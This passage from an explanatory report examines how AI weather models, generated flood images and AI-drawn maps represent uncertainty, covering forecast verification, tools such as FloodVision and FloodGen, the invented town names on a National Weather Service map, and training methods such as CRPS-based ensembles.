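Forecasters can still learn more about uncertainty from these storms than from the blizzard. If every ensemble member smooths away the strongest winds, the members could agree closely on a peak wind that is too low, and their spread wouldn't reveal the error. Forecasters can correct for this bias if they know about it, but they can't detect it from a detailed wind map alone.

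### What a season of verification can show

After each season, the Hurricane Center compares its forecasts and those of the main models with the storms' actual positions and strengths. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the official results for 2025. The table compares GDMI, the mean of DeepMind's ensemble, with the Center's forecasts.

| Region | Storm track | Wind strength |
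|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | GDMI slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead | Center better at 12 and 96 hours, otherwise about equal |
| Eastern North Pacific | GDMI better from 48 to 120 hours ahead | Center among the best at all times; GDMI the best single model up to 48 hours, but weaker than regional hurricane models after that |

The comparison uses the same forecasts for every model. It leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones because GDMI wasn't available yet. WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes AI models as beating the Center's forecast at nearly every lead time. That is fair for Atlantic tracks, where GDMI led at six of the eight lead times, though by a small margin.

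The results are strong evidence that DeepMind's average track is accurate. The comparison scores only the ensemble mean, so it doesn't test the spread among the ensemble's members. If every member had followed the same path as the mean, GDMI's errors would have been the same.

The Center does check the calibration of its forecasts of whether an area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. Forecasters state the chance in steps of 10%, and in 2025 they issued 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic. The two-day forecasts were generally well calibrated, although cyclones formed slightly more often than forecast when the stated chance was 70% to 90%. The seven-day forecasts were too low when the stated chance was 10% to 30%. A similar check of DeepMind's ensemble would show whether its probabilities are well calibrated, but it would need many storms.

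A single season could easily give the wrong impression of how accurate a forecast's stated uncertainty is. The Atlantic had 13 tropical storms in 2025. Suppose a region drawn around each of DeepMind's mean tracks is meant to contain the storm two-thirds of the time but contains it only half the time. If one forecast is checked per storm, correctly sized regions should contain about nine of the 13 storms. The regions that are too small would still contain nine or more in about one season in eight, and correctly sized ones would contain six or fewer in about one season in ten.

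The Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts that year, but it issues one every six hours, so many of them concern the same storm and share much of the same error. If all 240 were independent, a correct region would score about 160 hits and the smaller one about 120, an unmistakable difference. Because they overlap, they are equivalent to somewhere between 13 and 240 independent cases.

Combining several seasons would help, but the models change quickly. Lowry told NPR that updates to AI models take months or even weeks, so a three-year record could mix several versions. Developers can instead run a new version on past storms. EconoTimes cites a study of cyclones in 2023 and 2024 in which DeepMind's model had an average five-day track error of 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Track error also measures accuracy, not calibration.

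The official report for 2026 isn't out yet. According to Lowry, preliminary figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, show that by mid-October DeepMind's model was more accurate than the Center's official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. For wind strength, the model was about as accurate as the Center up to 6 September, and HCCA was the best aid, according to WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

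As forecasters come to rely on DeepMind's model, agreement between their aids will become harder to interpret. In April 2026, CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University, reported in *New Publication* (2026) that it and the Hurricane Center were reworking HCCA to include the model. If they had finished by October, the two aids the Center favored for Isaias were no longer independent, and their agreement on the storm's path was weaker evidence than it appeared.

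## What do generated flood scenes and AI-drawn maps leave out?

A generated picture of a flooded street shows one depth of water from one scenario and leaves out the other possible depths and the chance of each. Hurricane forecasters compare several models and know from past seasons how large each one's errors tend to be, but people who see a picture of their own street under water usually have nothing to compare it with. Maps and charts from an image generator may also have the wrong place names or numbers.

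### From a storm to a flooded street

A flood scene comes at the end of a chain of models. *New AI tool generates realistic satellite images of future flooding* (Chu, 2024) describes the usual chain for a hurricane. One model forecasts the storm's track, another simulates its winds over the region, and a third estimates how far the wind will push nearby water onto land. A hydraulic model then calculates where the water goes and produces a color-coded map of flood heights. To turn that map into a scene, developers use a generative model to add water to a photograph of the place.

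For floods decades ahead, the chain starts earlier, with a scenario for greenhouse gas emissions. *Actionable Flood-Risk Information* explains that the choice of scenario, the downscaling method and the weather generator (a program that produces artificial weather records) all add uncertainty to the flood estimate. For rivers, a hydrological model then estimates the flow that enters the hydraulic model.

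The table lists what is uncertain at each step and what a finished scene shows of it.

| Step | What is uncertain | What one scene shows |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | How far the sea will rise, or which storm will come | One scenario |
| Water level | The storm's track, speed and strength, and the tide when it arrives | One height |
| Terrain | The exact height of roads and doorsteps | One waterline |
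| Street photograph | What the street will look like by then | The street on the day the camera passed |
| Generated water | Waves, currents and debris | Whatever water the model learned to draw |

An invented example shows how much can disappear. Suppose the best estimate for a street is 60 cm of water, a little above an adult's knee. Suppose also that the errors are independent, with standard deviations of 20 cm for the sea level, 40 cm for the surge and 15 cm for the terrain. Together they amount to

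√(20² + 40² + 15²) ≈ 47 cm.

If the errors follow a bell curve, the street has about a 10% chance of staying dry and a 20% chance of more than 1 m of water. The scene shows water a little above the knee, and it would look the same if the total error were 5 cm. Errors in terrain height also move the water's edge. On a street that rises 1 cm per meter, a 15 cm error moves the edge by 15 m, enough to put another house or two in the water.

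Running the image generator again wouldn't show how uncertain the flood depth is. Unlike in a generated rain forecast, new noise changes little except ripples and reflections, because the flood model has already fixed the water level. Fifty pictures would all show 60 cm of water, and a viewer could easily mistake their agreement for confidence in the forecast.

### FloodVision and its labels

Climate Central (2023), a US non-profit that researches and communicates climate science, launched FloodVision in March 2023. Its vehicles drive along coastal streets with four cameras, GPS and lidar, which measures distances with pulses of light. A year later, Rizza (2024) presented plans for a tour of about 11,400 km from Maine to Texas at a New York City working group, in *Visualizing, Assessing, and Communicating Sea Level and Coastal Flood Risk with FloodVision*.

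The software uses these measurements to estimate the elevation of every pixel in a street image, and a generative model then adds water to a given depth above the road. Climate Central's *FloodVision* page advises journalists and officials to start from the National Hurricane Center's surge forecast when a storm approaches, pick out the neighborhoods or evacuation routes at risk, and ask Climate Central for matching pictures.

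The page's example of a surge forecast is "3 to 6 feet above ground level", or about 0.9 to 1.8 m. Three feet of water reaches an adult's waist, and six feet covers most people's heads. A single picture has to show one depth. If that depth comes from the Hurricane Center's surge map, it is a reasonable worst case, but viewers who see only the picture may think it is the flood forecasters expect.

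Climate Central's rules deal with part of this problem. Users must label the picture a "modeled flood visualization" and name the scenario, such as the height of the surge or the amount of sea level rise. They must also credit Climate Central and explain what the picture shows and how the software generated it. Under the rules, the pictures should not replace guidance from the Hurricane Center or local officials. The rules don't require a probability or a range of depths.

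*FloodVision Case Study* includes a picture of the city hall in Fernandina Beach, Florida, under 5 feet 7 inches (170 cm) of water above the local high tide line. The caption identifies this as a flood with a 1% annual chance under the US government's "intermediate high" scenario for sea level in 2070. This is a much better label than "AI-generated image" because a reader can look up every part of it. But the 1% chance applies only if the sea rises as the scenario assumes, and the caption doesn't give the chance of that much rise. It also gives the water's height to the inch without a range.

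Climate Central also says that the pictures show water levels with "centimeter-level precision". That describes how exactly the software can place a chosen water level in a scene, and doesn't measure how far the real flood may differ from the forecast. Climate Central reports an average error of about 30 cm for a related product, a national model of the height at which water would enter each building.

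The software can raise or lower the water in any scene, so it could show the low and high ends of a forecast range side by side. Climate Central also suggests "what if" pictures after a near miss, such as how a surge that hit Texas would have looked in a Florida town. Someone who sees such a picture without its label could mistake it for a forecast or a photograph of a real flood.

### FloodGen and the chosen depth

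FloodGen starts from a depth that the user chooses. BetaNYC (2024), a civic group that helps New Yorkers use public data, built the website so that residents could campaign for flood protection. It covers ten flood-prone neighborhoods. Users pick a place on a map, see a street-level image, and switch between no flooding and three levels of water. Minor flooding is less than 4 inches (10 cm) deep, moderate flooding is up to 12 inches (30 cm), and major flooding is anything above that. (BetaNYC's announcement prints the lowest limit as 0.4 inches, but the team's slides for the same working group give 4.)

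The website uses CycleGAN, a generative adversarial network that learns to turn one kind of picture into another, here dry streets into flooded ones. CycleGAN doesn't need photographs of the same street before and after a flood. The team controls the depth of the painted water by comparing its height with lidar measurements of the ground.

FloodGen's map shows flood probabilities, including the areas with a 1% and a 0.2% annual chance of coastal flooding. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one flood in those areas is about 26% and 6%, respectively. But the pictures show the same three depths everywhere, and nothing links those depths to the probabilities on the map, so a resident of the 1% zone doesn't learn whether to expect a minor or a major flood. The major level also has no upper limit, so it covers both 30 cm of water and 2 m.

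BetaNYC marks every generated picture with a FloodGen logo and states that the pictures do not predict future events. That disclaimer is fair because the flood depth in each picture comes from a menu. But BetaNYC's *FloodGen* website describes its contents less accurately, as "photorealistic images of predicted flooding".

BetaNYC also points out that the pictures look surreal, with clear skies, calm water free of debris, and distortions where the water meets other objects. These flaws may help viewers recognize a picture as artificial, but they can also make a flood look milder than it would be, because much of a real flood's danger comes from moving water and floating debris.

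### What a physical flood model adds

FloodVision and FloodGen both constrain their pictures with measured elevations. A team at MIT, led by Björn Lütjens, tested an image model without physical constraints. They trained a generative adversarial network on satellite images of Houston from before and after Hurricane Harvey in 2017, then had it draw the flooding for the same areas. The results looked like ordinary satellite images, but according to Chu, some showed floods where water could not have reached, such as on higher ground. A publisher could not correct this error by labeling the image.

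The team then also gave the network the output of a physical flood model, and the flooded area in the new pictures matched the model's pixel by pixel. An earlier version of the study, *Physically-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks for Coastal Flood Visualization* (2021), measured how well the drawn floods matched the real one. Its score is the area flooded in both the picture and reality, divided by the area flooded in either. A perfect match scores 1, and no overlap scores 0. The last column of the table converts each score into a share that is easier to understand.

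| Method | Overlap score | Share of the drawn flood in the right place, if its total size is right |
|---|---|---|
| Image model alone | 0.226 | 37% |
| Image model with a detailed flood map | 0.502 | 67% |
| Image model with a coarse flood map | 0.365 | 53% |
| Coarse flood map as a plain colored overlay | 0.361 | 53% |

The detailed flood map more than doubled the score. With the coarse map, the realistic picture was hardly more accurate than the plain overlay. Nearly all the information about where the water went therefore came from the flood map, while the image model made the picture look like a flood. Viewers can't see the difference in accuracy, because pictures made from either map look like satellite images.

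Even in the best version, about a third of the drawn flood would be in the wrong place, and that was for a past storm. Before a hurricane arrives, errors in its forecast track would add to the mismatch. The "pixel by pixel" match is with the flood model, so the picture also reproduces that model's mistakes.

The researchers could have used image models that capture a range of outcomes, but they chose the model that gives the most photorealistic result and left ensembles of pictures to future work. Related research has also mostly focused on photorealism rather than predictive accuracy, according to *Generating Aerial Flood Prediction Imagery*.

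The MIT method is a proof of concept. Lütjens's team would need many more satellite images to train it for other regions, where floodwater and buildings look different.

### The case for vivid pictures

Many people ignore flood warnings, and the developers of these pictures want to change that. Lütjens told Chu that one of the biggest challenges is getting people at risk to evacuate, and that satellite-style pictures might be more tangible and emotionally engaging than a map in red, yellow and blue. BetaNYC likewise argues that overhead maps distance viewers from a flood's impact.

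Some evidence supports this. In NYU's *New 3D flood visualizations help communities understand rising water risks*, 92% of the residents of Sunset Park, Brooklyn, who compared the two formats preferred a moving 3D simulation of rising water to a traditional map. This doesn't show that they understood the simulation better, and the US Navy studies found that users often prefer displays that make them perform worse. But in the experiment with an invented hurricane, a photograph of a surge made more people say they would leave, even though it barely changed their sense of the risk. A picture also shows what "3 feet above ground" would mean at one's own front door, which a surge map leaves to the imagination.

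In *Expert Perceptions of Uncertainty Communication in 3D Visualizations of Coastal Hazards* (Stempel, Becker and Nasr-Azadani, 2023), 97 of 115 US experts said semi-realistic 3D scenes of storm surge were appropriate for communicating risk, 3 said they weren't, and 15 didn't answer. The experts included emergency managers, scientists, engineers and government officials. They saw four scenes, three of which showed towns in Rhode Island with the expected damage to buildings.

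Published guidance favors flat maps and discourages 3D scenes, partly because few experiments have tested how audiences react to them and partly because realistic detail can imply more certainty than the models support. The experts knew about these dangers. Of the 91 who answered a question about labels, 61 wanted public pictures of storm surge to include a description of the scientific uncertainty, 6 wanted a simplified version, and 14 wanted none. Only one thought including uncertainty would make the pictures less effective, although 23 worried that the public doesn't understand probability.

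The experts disagreed about how the scenes might mislead. Fifteen feared that people would underestimate the danger, and 14 feared exaggeration or inaccuracy. Experts who had worked with or near the team that made the scenes tended to worry about understatement, while those who had only seen the scenes before tended to worry about overstatement. Stempel and colleagues couldn't tell whether the first group knew the data better or was more invested in the work.

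A flood scene can understate the risk because it shows damage only where the water reaches. Someone whose house stands just outside the flooded area may feel safer after seeing it, much as people outside the hurricane cone do. Stempel and colleagues cite earlier research in which local flood pictures sometimes reduced concern.

The survey measured expert opinion and didn't test what the public understood. The experts came from email lists for people working on coastal resilience, mostly around Rhode Island, and about half had some connection with the scenes. Conventional 3D software drew the scenes from model output, with simple colors for damage, and a photorealistic picture might have worried the experts more.

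One expert commented that the scenes were not really communicating risk. In response, Stempel and colleagues suggest presenting such pictures as visualizations of impacts. This seems right for generated scenes as well. A picture of 1 m of water in a street is good evidence of what that much water would do there, but it doesn't show how likely the flood is. The developers' strongest argument, that people need to see the consequences, applies only to the impact.

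### A wind forecast for towns that don't exist

In a flood scene, the photograph of the street is usually real and the water is generated. A US National Weather Service map from January 2026 instead showed a real forecast with made-up place names.

On 3 January, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1332*, the Weather Service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie in Idaho. Mellen's Washington Post article *‘Whata Bod’* describes the map, which gave a 10% chance of high winds for "Orangeotild" and showed that "Whata Bod", just to the south, would escape the stronger gusts. Neither town exists, and several other names on the map were misspelled or invented.

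Erica Grow Cei, a spokeswoman for the agency, said a local office had used AI to create a base map, the background of towns and boundaries on which forecasters display information. She said the map "inadvertently displayed illegible city names" and that the office quickly corrected it. The post came down on the Monday, the day the newspaper asked about it. The agency said its staff don't commonly use AI for public content but aren't prohibited from doing so.

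The wind forecast may have been good, and unlike a flood scene, the map did state a probability. But a probability is useful only if people know which place it is for. Residents may have been unable to tell which figure applied to their own town, and no one could check later whether the 10% for Orangeotild was well calibrated.

An earlier forecast graphic, posted by the office in Rapid City, South Dakota, on 25 November 2025, had similar faults. It contained misspelled place names and the logo of Google's Gemini, an AI system that can generate images. The agency didn't confirm whether AI had made it. John Sokich, who worked at the Weather Service for 45 years, told the newspaper that the agency's policy is to label experimental products, and thought the missing label was an oversight. A label might have made readers more careful, but they still wouldn't have known from it which towns were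 real.

Viewers had little reason to suspect the Idaho map, which looked like any other forecast graphic and came from the government's weather office. Nan Li, who studies visual science communication, writes in Open Forum's *AI images are undermining trust in science* that people judge a scientific image by whether it looks technically sophisticated, comes from a trusted institution and fits what they already believe. Only someone who knew the area or read the names closely was likely to notice the mistake.

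The error could also damage public trust in AI weather models, which had nothing to do with it. NOAA had announced its new AI forecasting models only the month before. Chris Gloninger, a former broadcast meteorologist, pointed out that a bad graphic doesn't mean the science behind those models is wrong. Meteorologists understand that distinction, but the public hears both the graphics and the models described as "AI."

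*Generative AI in Map-Making* (Affolter and Hurni, 2025) explains that image diffusion models struggle to produce accurate maps because users have little control over where things go and what they represent. Affolter and Hurni built a model that generates accurate maps in controlled styles and tested it with professional cartographers, whose responses suggested that it could help both experts and non-experts make maps faster. Generated street scenes could have the same problem, and *GeoFidelity-Bench* (2026) tests how faithfully street views generated from text match a particular block.

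### Can image generators draw an error range?

An image generator that gets town names wrong might also misplace the numbers in a chart. *IGenBench* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten image generators on infographics, which combine charts with text and illustrations. The researchers wrote 600 requests modeled on real infographics, and each request included the full data table. They split the requirements into 5,259 yes-or-no checks, such as whether the title was correct or whether the sizes of the shapes matched the numbers. Another AI model ran the checks, and its scores agreed closely with those of human experts.

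| Image generator | Checks passed | Graphics with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 90% | 49% |
| Seedream 4.5 (ByteDance) | 61% | 6% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 55% | 12% |
| Average of all ten | 39% | 7% |

Even the best generator made at least one mistake in about half of its graphics, because each graphic had to pass about nine checks. If each check had an independent 90% chance of passing, only about 40% of graphics would pass them all. When asked for 15 bubbles sized by the number of visits to 15 websites, Nano Banana Pro drew 16 and colored some of them wrongly.

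The generators did best on decoration and titles, and worst on the data. Across all ten, only 21% of graphics contained all the required data, and 26% of the checks on sizes and proportions passed. Nano Banana Pro did better, at 84% and 86%. These scores date from January 2026, and newer generators may do better. The pattern is still a reason for caution, because a chart with a polished title and attractive icons looks reliable even when its bars are wrong.

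None of the test's ten types of check covers error ranges, so the test doesn't show whether generators can draw them. The checks on sizes and proportions come closest, since the width of a shaded band in a temperature forecast also has to match a number. A wrong band would be harder to spot than a wrong bar. Designers often print a bar's value next to it, so a careful reader can notice a mismatch. They rarely print a band's width at every point, and a band half as wide as it should be looks just as plausible as the correct one.

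Tests for scientific figures have similar gaps. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026) notes that earlier tests of image generators don't define what makes a diagram correct or measure scientific text inside a picture. Its own test uses text-recognition software to measure the share of required labels that appear in a figure. This would catch a map that left out a real town. But it doesn't count extra labels, so a map that showed every real town and added the invented "Whata Bod" could still get full marks on that measure.

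Tang and colleagues also describe another way to automate charts, in which a language model writes plotting code and ordinary software runs it. They consider this method less flexible because it relies on templates and has trouble with illustrations such as icons. The restriction is an advantage for showing an error range, because the software draws the edges of the band exactly at the values in the code, and a forecaster can check those values before publishing the chart.

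## How can a model be made to report honest spread?

An error range is only as good as the ensemble behind it, however exactly software draws it. Developers can train a network on a score that rewards the right spread, widen the spread of a trained model's forecasts, or change what a diffusion model learns from. All of these have improved the spread in tests, but they took more computing time, made forecasts less realistic or lost information about individual cases.

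### Training on two forecasts at once

ECMWF's AIFS ENS and Google DeepMind's FGN are both trained to minimize the CRPS, a score equal to the ensemble members' average distance to the observation minus half their average distance from each other. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes the research model behind AIFS ENS, and *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN.

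During training, the network makes at least two forecasts from the same weather, each with its own random noise. For two members x₁ and x₂ and an observation y, the version of the score that corrects for the tiny ensemble is

score = ½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

The first part rewards accuracy and the second rewards variety. The table gives the score in mm/h for the rain band, which is equally likely to bring 10 mm/h to A or miss it.

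| The two members' forecasts for A | Rain falls at A | A stays dry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 10 mm/h | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Both 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| One 10 mm/h, the other 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the members disagree, one of them is right, and the credit for their distance cancels the other's error. But the network can't arrange for them to disagree, because it makes each one separately from separate noise. It can only learn how often to draw rain. If rain falls at A with probability p and the network draws it with probability q, the average score is

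10(1 − p)q² + 10p(1 − q)²,

which is lowest when q = p. With p at 50%, a network that always draws rain at A averages 5, and one that draws it half the time averages 2.5. If a mountain range made rain at A 90% likely, the network would do best to draw it in 90% of its maps. The score therefore rewards variety only as far as the weather is uncertain.

If one of the two members matches the observation exactly, this version of the score doesn't penalize the other, whatever its value. Lang and colleagues fixed this by mixing in 5% of the ordinary CRPS, which gives two members only half as much credit for being far apart.

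Training takes the most computing because every example needs several forecasts. ECMWF's finer version, on a grid of about 30 km, trained for about seven days on 128 AI chips, with only two ensemble members to save computing. Running the finished model takes little computing. FGN needs a single pass through the network for each 6-hour step, while a diffusion model needs many. FGN produces a 15-day forecast in just under a minute on one chip, eight times faster than GenCast, even though it is the larger model and takes twice as many steps.

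In ECMWF's tests, the CRPS-trained model beat the physics-based ensemble on most variables and lead times up to about two weeks ahead.

### How FGN keeps its maps coherent

A good CRPS at every grid point doesn't rule out maps that look like noise. FGN avoids most such noise by applying the same random numbers at every point on the globe, so they can't add separate speckle to each one. For each member and each time step, it draws 32 random numbers and feeds them into layers that rescale the signals inside the network. A forecast state contains about 87 million values, and within one network, all their random variation comes from those 32 numbers. Alet and colleagues speculate that under this restriction, the easiest way to score well everywhere is to learn how the weather in different places varies together.

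FGN also combines four networks, which its developers trained separately from different random starting weights. Each network produces 14 of the ensemble's 56 members. The 32 numbers represent the ways the weather could develop from the same input, and the differences between the networks represent uncertainty about the model itself.

The researchers compared FGN with a version of GenCast tuned for operational data, using forecasts for 2023, a year that neither model had trained on. FGN had a better CRPS on 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, by 6.5% on average. Its ratio of spread to error stayed close to 1 throughout, while GenCast's was slightly worse for the first five to seven days. FGN also scored 8.7% better on averages over areas from 120 km to more than 3,800 km across, which would be unlikely if its individual forecasts were incoherent as maps. Its tropical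 cyclone tracks were about as accurate three days ahead as GenCast's were two days ahead.

FGN's advantage over GenCast isn't due to the score alone. Each of FGN's networks has about 180 million adjustable weights, compared with 57 million in GenCast, and FGN forecasts in shorter time steps. But a single, smaller FGN network also beat GenCast on almost every measure.

Some of FGN's humidity maps contain a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the mesh inside the network. One of the networks trained during development also produced unstable forecasts, so the team replaced it.

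Training on an ensemble score doesn't guarantee a calibrated ensemble. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast weather and climate model without FGN's restriction, so its random noise is independent from point to point. One version was trained on the CRPS alone. Its maps were noisy, and its spread was too small, at 89% to 93% of the typical error after five days and 75% to 89% after 15. In the main version, a tenth of the training score compares the strength and position of the waves at each scale. That version's spread was within 4% of its error from the third day on, in every variable tested.

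### Stretching the spread afterwards

Forecasters can also correct a finished model by measuring how much too narrow its past ensembles were and widening new ones by that factor. *Multi-model ocean oxygen fields predicted by conditional diffusion models* (Vogt and Zanna, 2026) applies this correction to a model that estimates upper-ocean oxygen from temperature and salinity. The researchers trained the model on the output of several climate models, which disagree about ocean oxygen, and then tested it on climate models they had left out of the training.

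For each place on the map, they calculated

α = √(average squared error of the ensemble mean ÷ average variance of the members),

where the averages run over the climate models. They then moved every member away from the ensemble mean by that factor:

corrected member = mean + α × (member − mean).

To test the correction fairly, they calculated α for each climate model from the errors on the others. The median α was about 12, so at a typical place the original spread was about a twelfth of what it should have been. The range meant to contain the true value 96% of the time contained it 21% of the time before the correction and 87% afterwards. The CRPS improved for 11 of the 14 climate models tested. Stretching doesn't move the ensemble mean, so its error didn't change.

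The range still missed the true value about three times as often as it should have. The correction raised the average ratio of spread to error to 1.0, but the ratio for individual climate models ran from 0.2 to 2.7. If errors follow a bell curve, a 96% range at a ratio of 0.2 would contain the true value only about a third of the time, and one at 2.7 would contain it almost always but be far wider than necessary. Vogt and Zanna warn against reading the corrected spread as the uncertainty for a particular climate model.

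An invented rain forecast shows why a model's spread can be right on average but wrong in individual cases. Suppose settled and showery days are equally common, and two models make the same errors but have different spreads. All values are in millimeters.

| | Settled days | Showery days |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of both models | 1 | 7 |
| First model's spread, original | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First model's spread, corrected | 5 | 5 |
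| Second model's spread, original | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Second model's spread, corrected | 1 | 7 |

The average squared error is 25 and the average variance is 0.25 for both models, so α is 10 for both. After stretching, the second model has the right spread every day. The first model's spread is five times too wide on settled days and still too narrow on showery ones, although its average ratio is now perfect. Stretching can correct the average size of the spread, but it can't add information about which days are uncertain.

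Researchers can distinguish the two models by sorting forecasts by their spread and checking whether the error grows with it. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) sorts forecasts made ten days ahead into ten groups by spread. For three AI models trained as ensembles, the error in the group with the widest spread was 9 to 14 times that in the narrowest. For ensembles made by adding random changes to the weights of deterministic networks, it was 4 to 7 times as large. The spread of both kinds of ensemble therefore helps show where the forecast is doubtful. Some of the difference in error between groups probably comes from geography, though, because each group mixes places and dates, and the weather changes less from day to day in much of the tropics than farther from the equator.

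Stretching can also produce physically impossible members. Take an overconfident ensemble in which nine of ten maps put the rain band over A and one puts it over B, when the true chances are equal. The spread at each place is 3 mm/h and the typical error of the mean is 6.4 mm/h, so α is about 2.1. After the correction, nine maps show 11 mm/h at A and −1 mm/h at B, and the tenth shows −10 mm/h at A and 20 mm/h at B. The spread is now right, but every map contains negative rain, and the ensemble mean favors A as strongly as before.

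### Rewarding a diffusion model for its forecasts

A diffusion model's usual training doesn't compare a set of finished forecasts with what happened, so it doesn't correct a spread that is too small. Developers can add this comparison in a second stage of training that rewards the model for good forecasts.

Jacq, Couairon and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation*, tried this at Google DeepMind with GenCast, which runs its network 59 times for each 12-hour step. They first trained a faster copy to imitate GenCast in fewer passes, then tuned the copy with the CRPS as the reward. To keep its output natural, they also penalized it for drifting from the untuned copy. The tuned copy was 7.5 times faster than GenCast, more accurate on 93% of the weather variables, and better calibrated. Its spread was also much better than imitation alone had produced.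 They rewarded only the 12-hour forecasts, but forecasts up to seven days ahead improved too.

FitzRoy, a rain model from Apple and its university partners, uses a different reward. Sener, Avati and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion*, published it at the end of October 2026. It forecasts rain over the contiguous United States for up to 24 hours ahead on a 1 km grid, and two separate parts of it produce the output:

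- **The probability part** gives the chance of each amount of rain at any chosen point. It divides hourly rain into 401 classes and learns from how often each one occurred.
- **The map part** is a diffusion model that draws complete rain maps.

The researchers tuned the map part by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its results. The model drew several maps for the same past situation. Maps received higher rewards if they had rain in about the right place (within a 25 km neighborhood) and the right frequency of light and heavy rain. A penalty kept the tuned model close to the original.

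Sener and colleagues report both realistic detail and calibrated probabilities. The maps had nearly as much variation at each scale as radar images, and the tuning didn't reduce that variation. The probabilities showed no systematic overconfidence at four rain thresholds. The tests covered eight weeks between October 2024 and July 2025. The calibration charts leave out any probability with fewer than 1,000 samples, but a single storm could supply that many on a 1 km grid.

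The first part of FitzRoy produces the calibrated probabilities, and the second produces the realistic maps. The test of the maps compared how often they showed light or heavy rain with how often each fell. A model that always drew the rain band over A would pass this test, since it would show the right amount of heavy rain overall.

The reward may even make the maps too similar. Suppose the rain band has a 60% chance of hitting A and a 40% chance of hitting B, and a map earns a point if it shows the right place. A model that draws the two outcomes in the correct proportions earns a point on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of days. One that always draws A earns a point on 60% of days, so a reward for single maps favors it. Jacq and colleagues avoided this problem by using the CRPS, which compares ensemble members with each other as well as with the observation. FitzRoy's penalty for moving away from the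 original model limits the effect, but the team also makes the drawing less random when it needs a single operational forecast. FitzRoy's maps are therefore probably closer to the most likely outcome than a fair sample would be.

### Must realism and calibration conflict?

Realism and honest spread need not conflict in principle. A perfect generative model draws each outcome as often as it would occur, so its maps are realistic and its spread is right. Blau and Michaeli proved a trade-off between realism and the accuracy of a single map, but it doesn't apply to the calibration of a whole ensemble. Any conflict in practice would have to come from training methods or limited data.

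The clearest sign of such a conflict comes from HRRRCast, an experimental NOAA model with a 3 km grid over the contiguous United States. In *Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional Weather Forecasting*, Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues (2026) compared HRRRCast's diffusion ensemble with a separate model that they trained on the CRPS, following FGN's recipe of 32 random numbers and two members. In ten-member ensembles, the CRPS-trained model's ratio of spread to error was closer to 1 for most variables and lead times, while the diffusion ensemble was consistently too narrow.

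NOAA's researchers still prefer the diffusion model because, they write, it preserves "sharper, more coherent storm structures". The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on spread, because they measured the spread of both models but not the sharpness of their storms. Their other tests show that sharp storms can have the wrong shape. Among storms of at least 144 km², HRRRCast's forecasts often had 1.3 to 2 times as many separate storms for the area covered as radar images did. The physics-based model it learned from had too few storms, and they were too large.

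FGN is evidence against a general conflict between realism and honest spread. Its maps kept about the right amount of fine detail in most variables, and it was better calibrated than GenCast, a diffusion model. McGibbon and colleagues also improved realism and spread together. Their earlier deterministic model had only 36% of the real variation in rain at the smallest scales on its grid, and the new one had 86%. GenCast was well calibrated in its own tests, which shows that a diffusion ensemble needn't be as narrow as HRRRCast's.

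But FGN's grid points are nearly 30 km apart, and McGibbon and colleagues' are about 110 km apart, so neither model can represent an individual thunderstorm. At storm scale, both of NOAA's ensembles were too narrow for hourly rain and radar reflectivity (the strength of the radar echo), so the CRPS didn't solve the problem there. FitzRoy is encouraging at that scale, but its realistic maps and its calibrated probabilities come from different parts of the system.

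For a direct test, testers could have FitzRoy draw fifty maps for each of many days, count how many show heavy rain over a given town, and compare that share with how often heavy rain fell there. If the maps were too alike, a forecast service could still publish one beside a probability from the other part of the model, but a viewer who looked through several maps would see more agreement than the probability supports.

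The choice also depends on which rainfall amounts matter. Carpenter and colleagues compared HRRRCast's forecasts of three-hour rainfall with those of NOAA's operational ensemble of physics-based models. HRRRCast's spread was much too narrow, and the physics-based ensemble's was too wide. The physics-based ensemble's probabilities were more reliable for light and moderate rain, while HRRRCast's were more reliable above 25 mm. HRRRCast had the better CRPS overall despite its narrow spread, so a better CRPS doesn't by itself mean that the spread is right.

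### Events unlike the training data

None of these methods can guarantee the right odds for an event with few or no counterparts in the archive. One reason is that the CRPS hardly changes when a model gives a rare risk no probability. Suppose a town has a 1% chance of 50 mm of rain and otherwise stays dry. A forecast with exactly the right odds has an average CRPS of 0.495 mm, and a forecast that rules out rain scores 0.500 mm, only about 1% worse. Carpenter and colleagues also interpret the narrow spread for rain that remains after CRPS training as a sign that forecasts of rare, intense storms are hard to calibrate.

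HRRRCast's developers partly compensate by giving heavy rain and strong radar echoes up to three times the usual weight in training. This improved forecasts of heavy events. Larger weights made the mix of weak and strong echoes less realistic, so the developers stopped at three.

Legasa, Doury and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches*, tested whether generated ensembles include the extremes. They had four AI models, two of them diffusion models, reproduce the daily rain that a detailed climate simulation gave for France and north-eastern Spain, using only the simulation's large-scale weather. The diffusion models matched the long-term statistics well, including the frequency of heavy rain. Yet for the most extreme days, none of the four models consistently included the simulated rain in its range of outcomes. This happened even though the test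 climate was no hotter than the training climate, since the models had trained on simulations up to 2100 with high greenhouse gas emissions and the test used a scenario with lower ones.

Some models also have fixed limits. HRRRCast cuts off any value outside the range in its training data, which begins in 2016. A member can break the record for one town, but it can't exceed the highest value in the archive for the whole country. FitzRoy's probability part puts all rain above 100 mm in an hour into a single class, so it can't distinguish 110 mm from 200.

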